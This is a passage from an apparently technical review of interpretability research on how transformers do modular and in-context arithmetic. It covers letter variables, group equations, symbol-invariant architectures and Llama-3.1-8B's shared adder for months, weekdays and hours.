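This result shows that the network learned to add, but not that it uses the same adder for sums with letters and plain sums, since two separate Fourier circuits could both generalise. A more direct test would leave a pair out of the sums with letters while keeping it in the plain sums, and vice versa. If the adder is shared, learning 1 + 3 from plain numbers should be enough to answer the same sum written with letters.

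They also kept certain letters out of one of the two operand positions during training. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on sums with letters in these new positions. For example, it might learn from 14 + b and then correctly answer b + 14.

The network had to train on about 25% of the number pairs to answer unseen plain sums within 30,000 steps. To handle sums of two letters, it needed about one such sequence for every five plain sums in the training data.

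### Learning the adder before the lookup

During the first 5,000 steps, the network learned plain addition and the isolated adder became accurate, but the network still couldn't use the letters reliably. Accuracy on sums with letters rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Before the jump, when one operand was a letter, the equals sign attended only to the other operand. Afterwards it attended to both, and the second head could match the letter marks.

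The one remaining gap was sums of two letters with b as the second operand, on which the network failed completely until about step 14,500. The first layer paid too little attention to b in that position, so the second layer couldn't find its value. By step 16,000 the problem had disappeared. (In one passage the paper describes b as barred from the first position, and in another from the second.) In a second training run, the network had similar trouble with k as the first operand.

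The order of events suggests that the network built an adder for numbers and later learned to supply it with fetched values. That would be a form of reuse, although the MLP could have changed in the meantime. Freezing the second head's output matrices, the MLP and the unembedding after 5,000 steps would show whether the early adder was already good enough. Most of the detailed analysis also comes from one training run.

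Exoo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this order, based on a simplified network whose adder and first layer are already in place. Suppose the second head puts weight r on the operand m and weight s on the assigned number n. In their idealised MLP, the scores are then

2rs for the right answer, m + n

r² for the wrong answer 2m

s² for the wrong answer 2n.

In the earlier example, m is 45 and n is 20. If r = 0.9 and s = 0.05, the right answer scores 0.09, while the wrong answer 31 (twice 45, modulo 59) scores 0.81. If both weights are 0.5, the right answer scores 0.5 and the two wrong answers score 0.25 each. Moving attention towards the assigned number therefore raises the score of the right answer.

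The effects of the two wrong answers cancel when averaged over all training problems. The remaining gradient mainly strengthens the match between a letter's mark at the equals sign and the same mark at its assigned number. Exoo and colleagues prove that strengthening this match is the dominant part of a single gradient step if there are many more numbers and positions than letters. Their experiment has 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 letters, so the theorem applies only loosely.

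This resembles the way an old circuit may guide new embedding columns, but here the gradient moves attention towards a number already in the right place on the circles.

The letter tokens have no positions on the circles. Their embeddings only need to distinguish the letters, and the number tokens supply all the values. The experiment therefore shows that the network can reuse its existing adder for any new symbol, as long as the sequence links that symbol to a number the network has already learned.

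### Letters known only from equations

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses letters instead of numbers. Each sequence contains up to 200 equations such as "hk=m", written with 16 letters, an equals sign and a comma. Each equation gives the result of combining two elements of a group. Most of the groups are cyclic, meaning they work like addition modulo some number, here from 3 to 10. The rest are the symmetries of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, where the order of the two elements can change the result.

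For every sequence, Todd and colleagues choose one or more groups and assign letters to their elements at random. The letter h might stand for 1 modulo 4 in one sequence and for a reflection of a pentagon in the next. The network has to predict the results of the equations, and its only information about what the letters mean comes from the earlier equations in the sequence.

The main network has four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 1,024. Its accuracy rose with the number of equations, and larger groups needed more equations. A network of width 128, which is enough for ordinary modular addition, reached only 13.3% accuracy on held-out questions.

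High accuracy can be misleading because equations often repeat within a sequence. The network could answer 45% of questions by copying an earlier equation after seeing 50 equations, and about 90% after seeing 200. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested questions for which neither the equation nor its reversed form appeared in the sequence. The main network still achieved near-perfect accuracy on these questions, after improving abruptly during training.

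### Copying, identity and elimination

Several methods can often solve the same sequence, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the network used. Todd and colleagues built five test sets, each designed so that one particular method would work. The table shows the network's accuracy after different numbers of equations.

| Method tested | Evidence in the sequence for the question xy = ? | 5 equations | 50 | 100 | 200 |
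|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | The same equation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | The reversed equation, yx = z | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | An equation showing that x or y is the identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Elimination | Equations that rule out wrong answers | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | Equations that can be chained together | 65% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

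Both kinds of copying depend mainly on one attention head in the last layer. When a question is repeated, this head attends to the earlier answer and raises that answer's score, much as an induction head would. When Todd and colleagues patched the head's activity from a sequence with a repeated equation into one without, the probability of the target answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. For reversed equations, the same head had an effect of 0.48.

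The head does not check whether reversing an equation is valid. In the symmetry groups, xy and yx can differ. On reversed equations from these groups, the head's highest-scoring letter was the one it attended to most in 97% of cases, but it was the right answer in only 32.5%. The head also copied false answers that Todd and colleagues inserted into the sequence.

The identity is the element that leaves every other element unchanged, like 0 in addition. If an earlier equation is "dc=c", then d is the identity, and the answer to "dp=" must be p. The network solves such questions with two heads in the last layer. One raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the identity, so the other letter has the highest score.

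Todd and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network's activity directly. They found a direction in this activity that separates questions involving the identity from the rest. Adding this direction to 5,000 questions without an identity made the network answer with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false equation that made the first letter look like the identity, the network chose the second letter 96.1% of the time. When the equation instead made the second letter look like the identity, the network chose the first letter 79.6% of the time.

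Elimination uses the fact that, within a group, combining x with two different elements always gives two different results. Suppose a sequence contains these equations from one group:

hh = t, ht = k, tk = h, tm = t

The question is "hk=". The letters seen so far in this group are h, k, t and m, and the answer must be one of them because combining two elements of a group always gives an element of that group (closure). The first two equations also have h on the left, which rules out their answers, t and k. The third, whose answer is h, also has k on the right, which rules out h and leaves m.

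This is correct if the letters m, h, t and k stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, since 1 + 3 = 0. But the method does not require those values.

Some of the network's attention heads lower the scores of answers from equations that share a letter with the question. One head places about 74% of its attention on the answers of equations with the same left letter, and another places 57% on those with the same right letter. Todd and colleagues also trained a 16-dimensional subspace of the last attention layer to represent the set of possible letters. They then copied the activity in this subspace from one sequence into another. In 99.8% of cases, the network gave the answer expected from taking the first sequence's possible letters and removing those that the second sequence eliminated.

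Todd and colleagues found a second subspace that transferred the eliminations almost perfectly, but only when they excluded questions about the identity. With those questions included, accuracy stayed at about 75%, which suggests that the network handles them separately. Both subspaces are linear and small compared with the network's width, and subspaces trained at most other places in the network failed. These results are therefore better evidence than an unrestricted non-linear map would give.

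### How much the three mechanisms explain

Todd and colleagues wrote a simple program for each of the five methods and counted how many questions the programs solved. On questions where neither kind of copying was possible, recognising the identity solved 28.7%, elimination another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, averaged over sequence lengths. Together they solved 84.7%, while the network averaged 87.3%.

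The apparent gap of 2.6 points assumes that the network solves every question that needs associativity. For example, "xg=f", "gh=y" and "fh=z" together imply that xy=z. The network was only about 60% accurate on the test set for this method after 50 equations. If it were equally accurate here, the known methods would explain about 78% of the questions, leaving roughly nine points unexplained. Part of the difference could come from guessing after elimination has removed most of the possible answers. The network might also use another method that the analysis missed.

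Another unexplained weakness is that elimination's accuracy fell from 97% after 50 equations to 76% after 200. This may be because the network can usually copy the answer in long sequences, so it gets little practice at elimination during training.

The three mechanisms also worked on groups that were absent from training. The training data included two of the five groups with eight elements, and the network did about as well on the other three. One of those three is the quaternion group, whose elements can't be described as positions on circles that combine by adding angles.

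The network also did well on semigroups, where (xy)z always equals x(yz) but an identity need not exist. In quasigroups, elimination is valid but chaining equations generally isn't. The network got at most about 50% of quasigroup questions right when copying was impossible, but it reached up to 100% after around 50 equations on those where elimination left only one answer. On magmas, which need not follow any rule, accuracy was close to zero. The network therefore did well where its known methods apply, which supports Todd and colleagues' account of those methods.

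### Why the paper reports no circles

The embeddings can't place the group elements on circles, because the letters stand for different elements in each new sequence. A network could still compute positions for the letters in its later layers and then add angles. For a group with a prime number of elements, it could put any letter except the one for the identity at position 1.

Finding the positions would take many steps, though. After choosing a letter h for position 1, the network would need the equation for hh to find position 2, another equation to find position 3, and so on. Each result depends on an earlier one, and a four-layer network can perform few such steps in sequence. Copying or eliminating answers takes far fewer steps. Even a two-layer network reached 93.5% accuracy on held-out questions.

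The training data also favored solutions without circles. Plain and commutative copying together solved about 80% of the training questions. The sequences mixed groups of different sizes, including groups where order matters, and elimination works for all of them without adjustment.

Todd and colleagues conclude from the mechanisms they identified that the network learned symbolic methods instead of a Fourier representation. They report no Fourier analysis of the network's hidden activity. Such an analysis would have to treat each sequence separately, because the network could assign a different letter to position 1 each time, and averaging over sequences would then hide any periodic pattern.

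The two experiments probably led to different solutions because Exoo and colleagues' sequences connect every letter to a number with a fixed embedding, while Todd and colleagues' do not. But the experiments also differ in the groups, the size of the networks and the form of the answers, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

A good intermediate test would define the letters' values with equations that include some known numbers. Park and colleagues used problems of this form, with unknowns, but did not examine how their network found an unknown's value. The network could have calculated a position on the circles for the unknown and then reused its adder. Gradually replacing the known numbers with letters would show when, if ever, the network switches to symbolic methods.

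### Making the network indifferent to names

In both experiments, the letters should be interchangeable, but neither network treated them exactly alike. Exoo and colleagues' network had trouble with b in one position long after it could handle the other letters. Todd and colleagues never used one letter, a, for the identity during training. When they trained probes to detect which letters the network had eliminated, the probe for a was the least accurate, at 77% compared with 81 to 87% for the others. They suggest that the missing training examples may explain this.

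*Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the transformer. The modified transformer processes one version of the sequence for each interchangeable token, in parallel. In the version for x, every x has an embedding that means "this token", while the other interchangeable tokens share a placeholder embedding. Tokens with a fixed meaning, such as a plus sign, keep their normal embeddings.

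The network processes all the versions with the same weights. To compare different tokens, it averages the hidden activity over the versions, then restores the activity from x's own version wherever x appears. At the output, the score for x comes from its own version, while the scores for tokens with a fixed meaning are averaged over all versions.

Swapping the names x and y only swaps the two versions of the sequence. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the output is the same except that the names are swapped. Işık and Li prove that this holds for any renaming. The network can also accept a new token without learning an embedding for it, because adding a token only requires another version of the sequence.

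They tested the design on copying and on two logic tasks, but not on modular arithmetic. In propositional logic, the network had to find true or false values that satisfy a formula. In linear temporal logic, which can describe what happens over time, it had to produce a sequence of events that satisfies a formula.

The first row of the table shows an ordinary transformer trained on the original 800,000 examples. For the second row, Işık and Li renamed the symbols in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order. For the third, they reduced the training data to 80,000 examples. The alpha-renaming baseline also uses a learned embedding for each symbol but appears to rename symbols at random during training.

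| Task and training data | Ordinary transformer | Alpha-renaming baseline | Symbol-invariant transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic, original | 95.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Propositional logic, fixed order | 41.6% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| Propositional logic, less data | 63.3% | 57.5% | 70.4% |
| Temporal logic, original | 98.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Temporal logic, fixed order | 34.1% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
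| Temporal logic, less data | 87.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% |

The ordinary transformer's accuracy collapsed when the training data always introduced the names in the same order, so it evidently relied on them. The symbol-invariant transformer was unaffected. But the alpha-renaming baseline recovered most of the lost accuracy in propositional logic and nearly all of it in temporal logic, so good accuracy on these tests did not require the new architecture. The architecture's advantages were guaranteed invariance to the names and better results from small training sets.

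Işık and Li also tested formulas with up to ten symbols and a length of up to 50, after training on at most five symbols and a length of 35. The best versions of their network reached 95.1% in propositional logic and 90.5% in temporal logic. The other methods did about as well in temporal logic, probably because handling several symbols was not the hardest part of the task. On a smaller sample of the same tests, GPT-5.2, a language model since replaced by newer ones, reached 99.5% in propositional logic and 81.5% in temporal logic.

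In another experiment, they converted ordinary trained transformers to a simpler form of the new design. They used one symbol's old embedding for "this token" and another's as the placeholder, kept all the other weights, and trained further. After one pass through the training data, the converted network for temporal logic scored 85.9% on the larger formulas, compared with 84.1% for the same design trained from scratch. In propositional logic, the converted network scored 70.1% and the one trained from scratch scored 72.4%.

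Işık and Li do not report freezing the body, so it is unclear how much of the old computation survived.

The design requires another copy of the hidden activity for each additional symbol, which Işık and Li expect to make it impractical with hundreds of symbols. They tested at most ten. The network also can't produce an interchangeable symbol that is missing from its input.

Number tokens with fixed values should not be treated as completely interchangeable, because exchanging 5 and 6 has to change some of the answers. Interchangeable treatment suits the letters in *Assign and Add* better. If the network processed the letters in this way and the numbers as usual, b would have to work in any position where the other letters work, even if it never appeared there during training, so the late failure on b could not occur.

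## Numbers, months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

The question "What month is six months after August?" contains the sum 6 + 8, but a month's name replaces the 8 and the answer wraps around at 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model answers it with the same circuit it uses for ordinary sums. They found that Llama-3.1-8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using neurons that also add plain numbers, and then converts 14 to February.

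Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a small model by current standards. It has 32 layers, each with attention and an MLP. At every token position, the layers add their outputs to a running vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream.

Earlier work had suggested a different method. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models place weekdays and months on circles, and reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition. On a circle with 12 positions, six steps from August lead straight to February. The small networks in the earlier sections work this way, so it was natural to expect Llama to do the same.

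### Accuracy and wrap-around

Feucht and colleagues used one question format for each task and tried every starting month, weekday or hour with every offset up to two full cycles. For months, that makes 12 × 24 = 288 questions. The plain sums had the form "a+b=", with both numbers from 1 to 100, and the model got 97.2% of them right.

The next table groups the other questions by their sum before any wrap-around, counting January and Monday as 1. August plus six is 8 + 6 = 14, so it belongs in the column for one to two cycles.

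| Task | Questions | Sum within one cycle | One to two cycles | Two to three cycles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 70.8% |

The model's accuracy drops whenever the count passes December, and drops further when it passes December twice. If the model rotated around a circle of months, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

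The model also did poorly on explicit modular arithmetic, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", even when Feucht and colleagues kept the sums in the same range as in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. So the model has no general modular adder that it can apply on request.

### Locating the addition

Feucht and colleagues looked for where the sum appears using distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns which part of a vector to copy. Suppose the first question is which month comes six months after October, and the second is which month comes two months after April. The method searches for a few directions in the residual stream that hold only the starting month. If it finds them, copying that part of the vector from the first question into the second should change the second answer from June to December, two months after October. The model's weights stay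 frozen.

They ran the search separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer, at every layer, and did the same for the other tasks. At the last token of the question, the three pieces of information appear in sequence:

1. From layer 15, the offset is present.
2. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting month is present too. Copying eight directions swaps the month correctly in 93.4% of test pairs, and copying another eight swaps the offset in 97.5%.
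3. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month falls by about 80 points, but eight directions now hold the answer and swap it in 85.2% of pairs.

Weekdays and hours gave similar results, with success rates of at least 94% for all three quantities. For plain sums, the answer also appeared after the MLP (96.6%), but swapping either input worked only about 62 to 64% of the time. The two numbers may already be partly combined when they reach the MLP.

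The search uses training and test pairs from the same small set of questions, so the learned directions may partly reflect those particular questions. It also doesn't show what form the answer takes. Feucht and colleagues addressed both problems by copying activity between tasks.

### Moving sums between tasks

The researchers combined the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum with those that hold the answer to a month question, then copied the model's activity along these directions from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if the count continues past December, regardless of the question. At layer 18, copying from sums produced the expected month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% for all three tasks.

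Copying in the other direction reveals more because it shows the number before the model converts it to a month. Copying the activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. Questions with the same month as their answer produced different numbers if their sums differed, such as 9 and 21 for September.

On a circle with period T, numbers that differ by T share a position. A circle with a period of 12 months therefore could not distinguish between sums that mean the same month. The table shows the positions of three sums that all mean February.

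| Period of the circle | 2 | 14 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With period 12, the sum wraps around automatically, as it does in the networks that learned modular addition. The decimal periods instead give the model an ordinary sum, which it has to wrap around in a later step.

Many of the model's mistakes seem to come from the later step of turning the sum into a month. For month questions that it answered wrongly, copying the activity into a plain addition problem still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model had the correct sum, 30, but failed to turn it into June.

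Copying the sum from "six months after August" made 114 more likely as well as 14, and the model sometimes answered with the larger number. The success rate of over 60% for months counts both answers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model never needs a hundreds digit for months. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) fit this explanation, since all six divide 100 and 14 and 114 therefore have the same position on every circle. The model distinguishes the two numbers in plain sums, so it must have some other signal for the hundreds, which the month questions apparently don't supply.

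### Steering the circles

Feucht and colleagues found those six periods with linear probes trained on plain sums. For each period up to 150, they trained probes to predict the cosine and sine of the sum's angle from the residual stream. Earlier studies had found similar circles for plain numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) showed that moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number accordingly.

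The probes, trained only on plain sums, also showed circles when applied to months, weekdays and hours. To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues changed the positions on them and checked how the answer changed. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so moving the positions to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average over all questions, the answer changed as expected in every task.

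However, the steering required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where some of the research team work, describes the steering as proof that the model uses these structures, but says in a footnote that the enlarged circles leave the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". Results also varied by question, with steering working well for "seven months after January" and largely failing for "three months after January". The evidence that the tasks share a sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that these six circles fully describe it.

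### How the model numbers the weekdays

Unlike months, weekdays have no fixed conventional numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into plain sums, the results were four higher than they would be if Monday were 1. For example, "three days after Wednesday" gave 10 instead of 6, so the model seems to count Monday as 5 and Saturday as 10.

A shift like this doesn't cause wrong answers as long as the conversion from sums to weekdays undoes it. The same is true of the relabellings derived earlier for networks with new answer tokens.

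The steering experiment seemed to require a different numbering, with Saturday as 0, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it. But the two numberings may be compatible. For weekdays, the experiment changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which the numbers 0 to 6 have the same positions as 10 to 16. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, Monday is 12 again, and so on up to Friday at 16, which puts the days in the same positions on those circles as numbering them from Saturday as 0.

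This requires the model to treat a steered 5 as 15 (Thursday) rather than 5 (Monday). It might do so because no weekday question has a sum of 5 in this numbering, and only "one day after Monday" has a sum of 6.

The model must use something besides those three circles for weekdays. With Monday counted as 1, a sum of 4 means Thursday and a sum of 14 means Sunday, but both sums have the same position on each circle. The model still answers most questions of both kinds correctly.

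### The 28 neurons

For each neuron, the MLP in layer 18 adds a vector to the residual stream, scaled by that neuron's activity. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each vector's length lies in the directions that hold the answer. For a random vector and 16 directions, the share would be about 0.06. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye.

For plain sums, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all of these were among the 28 except one of the neurons for hours. The tasks therefore share neurons but don't all rely on the full set. For example, two neurons with period 100 matter only for plain sums, the only task in which the sum can exceed 72.

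The 28 neurons fall into separate groups by period. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output points along the circle with the same period. Each group moves the vector to roughly the right position on its circle. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the right position is 0 on the circle with period 2, 2 on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 20, and 22 on the circles with the two largest periods.

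The short periods help separate neighbouring sums, as the multiple frequencies do in the small network at p = 113. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to the months next to the correct one.

Llama's neurons can also multiply more directly than the ReLU neurons in that network. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mostly on the starting hour and another that depends mostly on the offset. In one neuron with period 5, the first factor responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the second to offsets that are one more than a multiple of five. For plain sums, both factors in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the same neurons receive their inputs in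 a somewhat different form.

### What removing the neurons does

Feucht and colleagues set the activity of the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate test did the same to all the other neurons in the MLP. The table shows the model's accuracy in each test.

| Task and offsets | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
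| Weekdays, 8–14 | 44.9% | 26.5% | 16.3% | 14.3% |
| Months, 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Months, 13–24 | 48.6% | 63.9% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Hours, 25–48 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

(The rows for the second cycle are calculated. The paper labels its own rows as covering only the larger offsets, but its percentages match whole numbers of questions only if they cover both cycles, so the figures here subtract the first.)

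Removing the 28 neurons damages all four tasks, as expected if the tasks share a circuit. Removing the other 99.8% of the MLP does much less harm to plain sums and to questions with small offsets, so removing a random set of 28 neurons would probably have little effect. Feucht and colleagues also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activity, which cut accuracy on plain sums to 3%.

With the 28 neurons removed, the model performs close to chance on larger offsets but still answers 37 to 51% of the questions with small offsets correctly. It may have memorised some of those answers, such as the month after March, or other layers may do part of the addition.

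For months with offsets of 13 to 24, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 63.9% when only the 28 neurons were active, so other neurons in the layer must have caused some of the mistakes. For weekdays and hours, however, accuracy at large offsets fell by about half, which suggests that the set of 28 leaves out something those tasks need. For plain sums, most of the extra errors occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues think their threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

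### The circles of weekdays and months

The circles that Engels and colleagues found exist in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle of weekdays at the weekday's own token across many layers. But at the last token, where the addition takes place, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer is already present after layer 18.

The two studies' intervention results don't necessarily conflict. Changing a weekday's position on its circle should change the model's answer whether the model adds by turning that circle or by first converting the weekday to a number. Such an experiment therefore shows that the circle identifies the weekday, but not how the model adds.

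Llama-3.1-8B may treat the weekday circle as seven separate states rather than a continuous range. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the report by Engels and colleagues that the circle represents time continuously, with late hours closer to the next day. Adding a clock time moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving a weekday along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. These results fit the account of Feucht and colleagues well, because seven separate states are enough to look up a weekday's number, but Gupta and colleagues did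 not study how the model adds.

### When number embeddings form usable circles

The model's representations of numbers, unlike those of months, contain decimal circles. Fu, Zhou and colleagues studied where these circles come from in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), using the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. They used a Fourier transform to look for periodic patterns in the embeddings and trained linear probes to read a number's remainder modulo T from its embedding.

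The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in all the language models that Fu and colleagues examined, in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. The counts contain these waves because the frequency of a number depends partly on its last digit.

Readable remainders were much less common. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, the probes scored 85 on a transformer but about 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's waves were stronger. The LSTM's average embeddings differed between the ten last digits, but numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped.

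To see what the transformer learns from, they altered its training text.

| Change to the text | Score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Only one neighbouring token visible | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

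The waves remained after all of these changes. Usable circles therefore depend on the words and other numbers around each number, as well as on the architecture and the optimiser. Changing the transformer's optimiser lowered its score from 85.4 to 72.1.

This is a reason for caution about the tests of reuse described earlier. Even if the old key frequencies appear in a new embedding, the body may be unable to use them because the new tokens may vary too much in other ways.

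Networks can also learn decimal circles from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, written with three digits per token. Each token of the answer is then the sum of two three-digit numbers, plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so ordinary addition contains modular addition as a subtask. Probes for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became nearly perfect. When every number fitted in a single token, the subtask disappeared, and the embeddings varied with the optimiser and the random seed. In base 15, probes could read the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

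In the networks trained on ordinary text, remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 could be read only at near-chance accuracy. Remainders modulo 12 can't have been fully readable either, because a number's remainder modulo 12 determines its remainder modulo 3. Embeddings like these have no circle of period 7 for the week or period 12 for the year.

Llama may add months in base 10 because its decimal circles for numbers were already useful for many other tasks, so it only had to translate each month into a number. Turning a circle of months would also have required new circles for the offsets. Goodfire suggests more generally that a model with limited parameters benefits from reusing them for related tasks. Neither explanation has direct evidence from Llama's training, and Fu and colleagues leave open how their results apply to weekdays and months.

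### Whether a shared circuit justifies trust

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use Llama's shared adder in a philosophical argument about when to trust a model. They argue that past accuracy is not enough to justify trust in a new and unusual case, because a model can score well by relying on shortcuts. In their view, the process inside the model that produces the answer can justify that trust.

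They distinguish two kinds of evidence for trusting a model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, suggested which symptom to ask a pregnant patient about, researchers traced the answer through an internal representation of the disease preeclampsia. Because the links they traced concern that disease, they support trusting the model only in similar diagnoses. Finding a circuit that works regardless of content supports broader trust. Their main example in a language model is Llama's adder, which they expect to handle new examples of addition in its various forms.

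They say this requires that the circuit be present, that the question activate it correctly, and that its result control the answer. They also require a statement of the range of cases in which all this holds. The experiments by Feucht and colleagues are a good test of these conditions, and Llama meets only some of them.

The circuit is present, but how well a question activates it depends on the wording. When Feucht and colleagues rephrased the month question as one about when a pregnant woman will give birth, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 18.8%. Accuracy was 40.8% on a weekday question about a deadline, but 95.2% on another rewording. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for every wording, so the model uses them each time, even though it often answers incorrectly.

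The adder also doesn't reliably control the answer. The model often had the right sum for a month question and still named the wrong month. Queloz and Beckmann write that later layers apply a modulo 12 operation, but Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, and the accuracy figures suggest a less general method. A modulo operation would convert 26 to February as reliably as it converts 14. The model may instead have learned which month goes with each of the smaller sums.

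Explicit modular arithmetic gives the clearest reason not to trust the model broadly. The model can add 8 and 6, and it can convert 14 to February, but it does poorly on the same kind of sum when the question says "mod 12". The shared adder is therefore a reason to expect a correct sum in some new settings, but not a correct answer, which also depends on converting the inputs to numbers and the sum back. Queloz and Beckmann's conditions allow for this, but under them the circuit justifies much narrower trust than their example suggests.

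The range of tested cases is small too. The sums go up to 36 for months, 21 for weekdays, about 72 for hours and 200 for plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction, such as "four months before July", or the number of months between two dates.

They also studied a single model and say other models may not have the mechanism. Circles for plain numbers are more widespread. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in three language models, including GPT-J. But a model can have such circles without using the same adder for months and numbers. Queloz and Beckmann themselves describe another method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit.

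The most important limit of this evidence is that none of Llama's tokens were new. "August", "Friday" and "8" appeared throughout its pretraining, so the model had many chances to learn how they relate. Exoo and colleagues' small transformer learned plain addition first and then began to look up values for letters, but nobody has shown that Llama learned in this order. Number and month tokens may have shaped the 28 neurons together, in which case they share a circuit, but Llama did not reuse an existing circuit for new tokens.

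One could test this by giving Llama 12 new tokens for the months, freezing all its other weights, and training only the new embedding columns on some of the month questions. A solution exists, because copies of the old columns would work. If the model then answered other month questions correctly, and copying its activity into plain sums gave numbers such as 14, the model would be using its existing adder on tokens that played no part in forming it.
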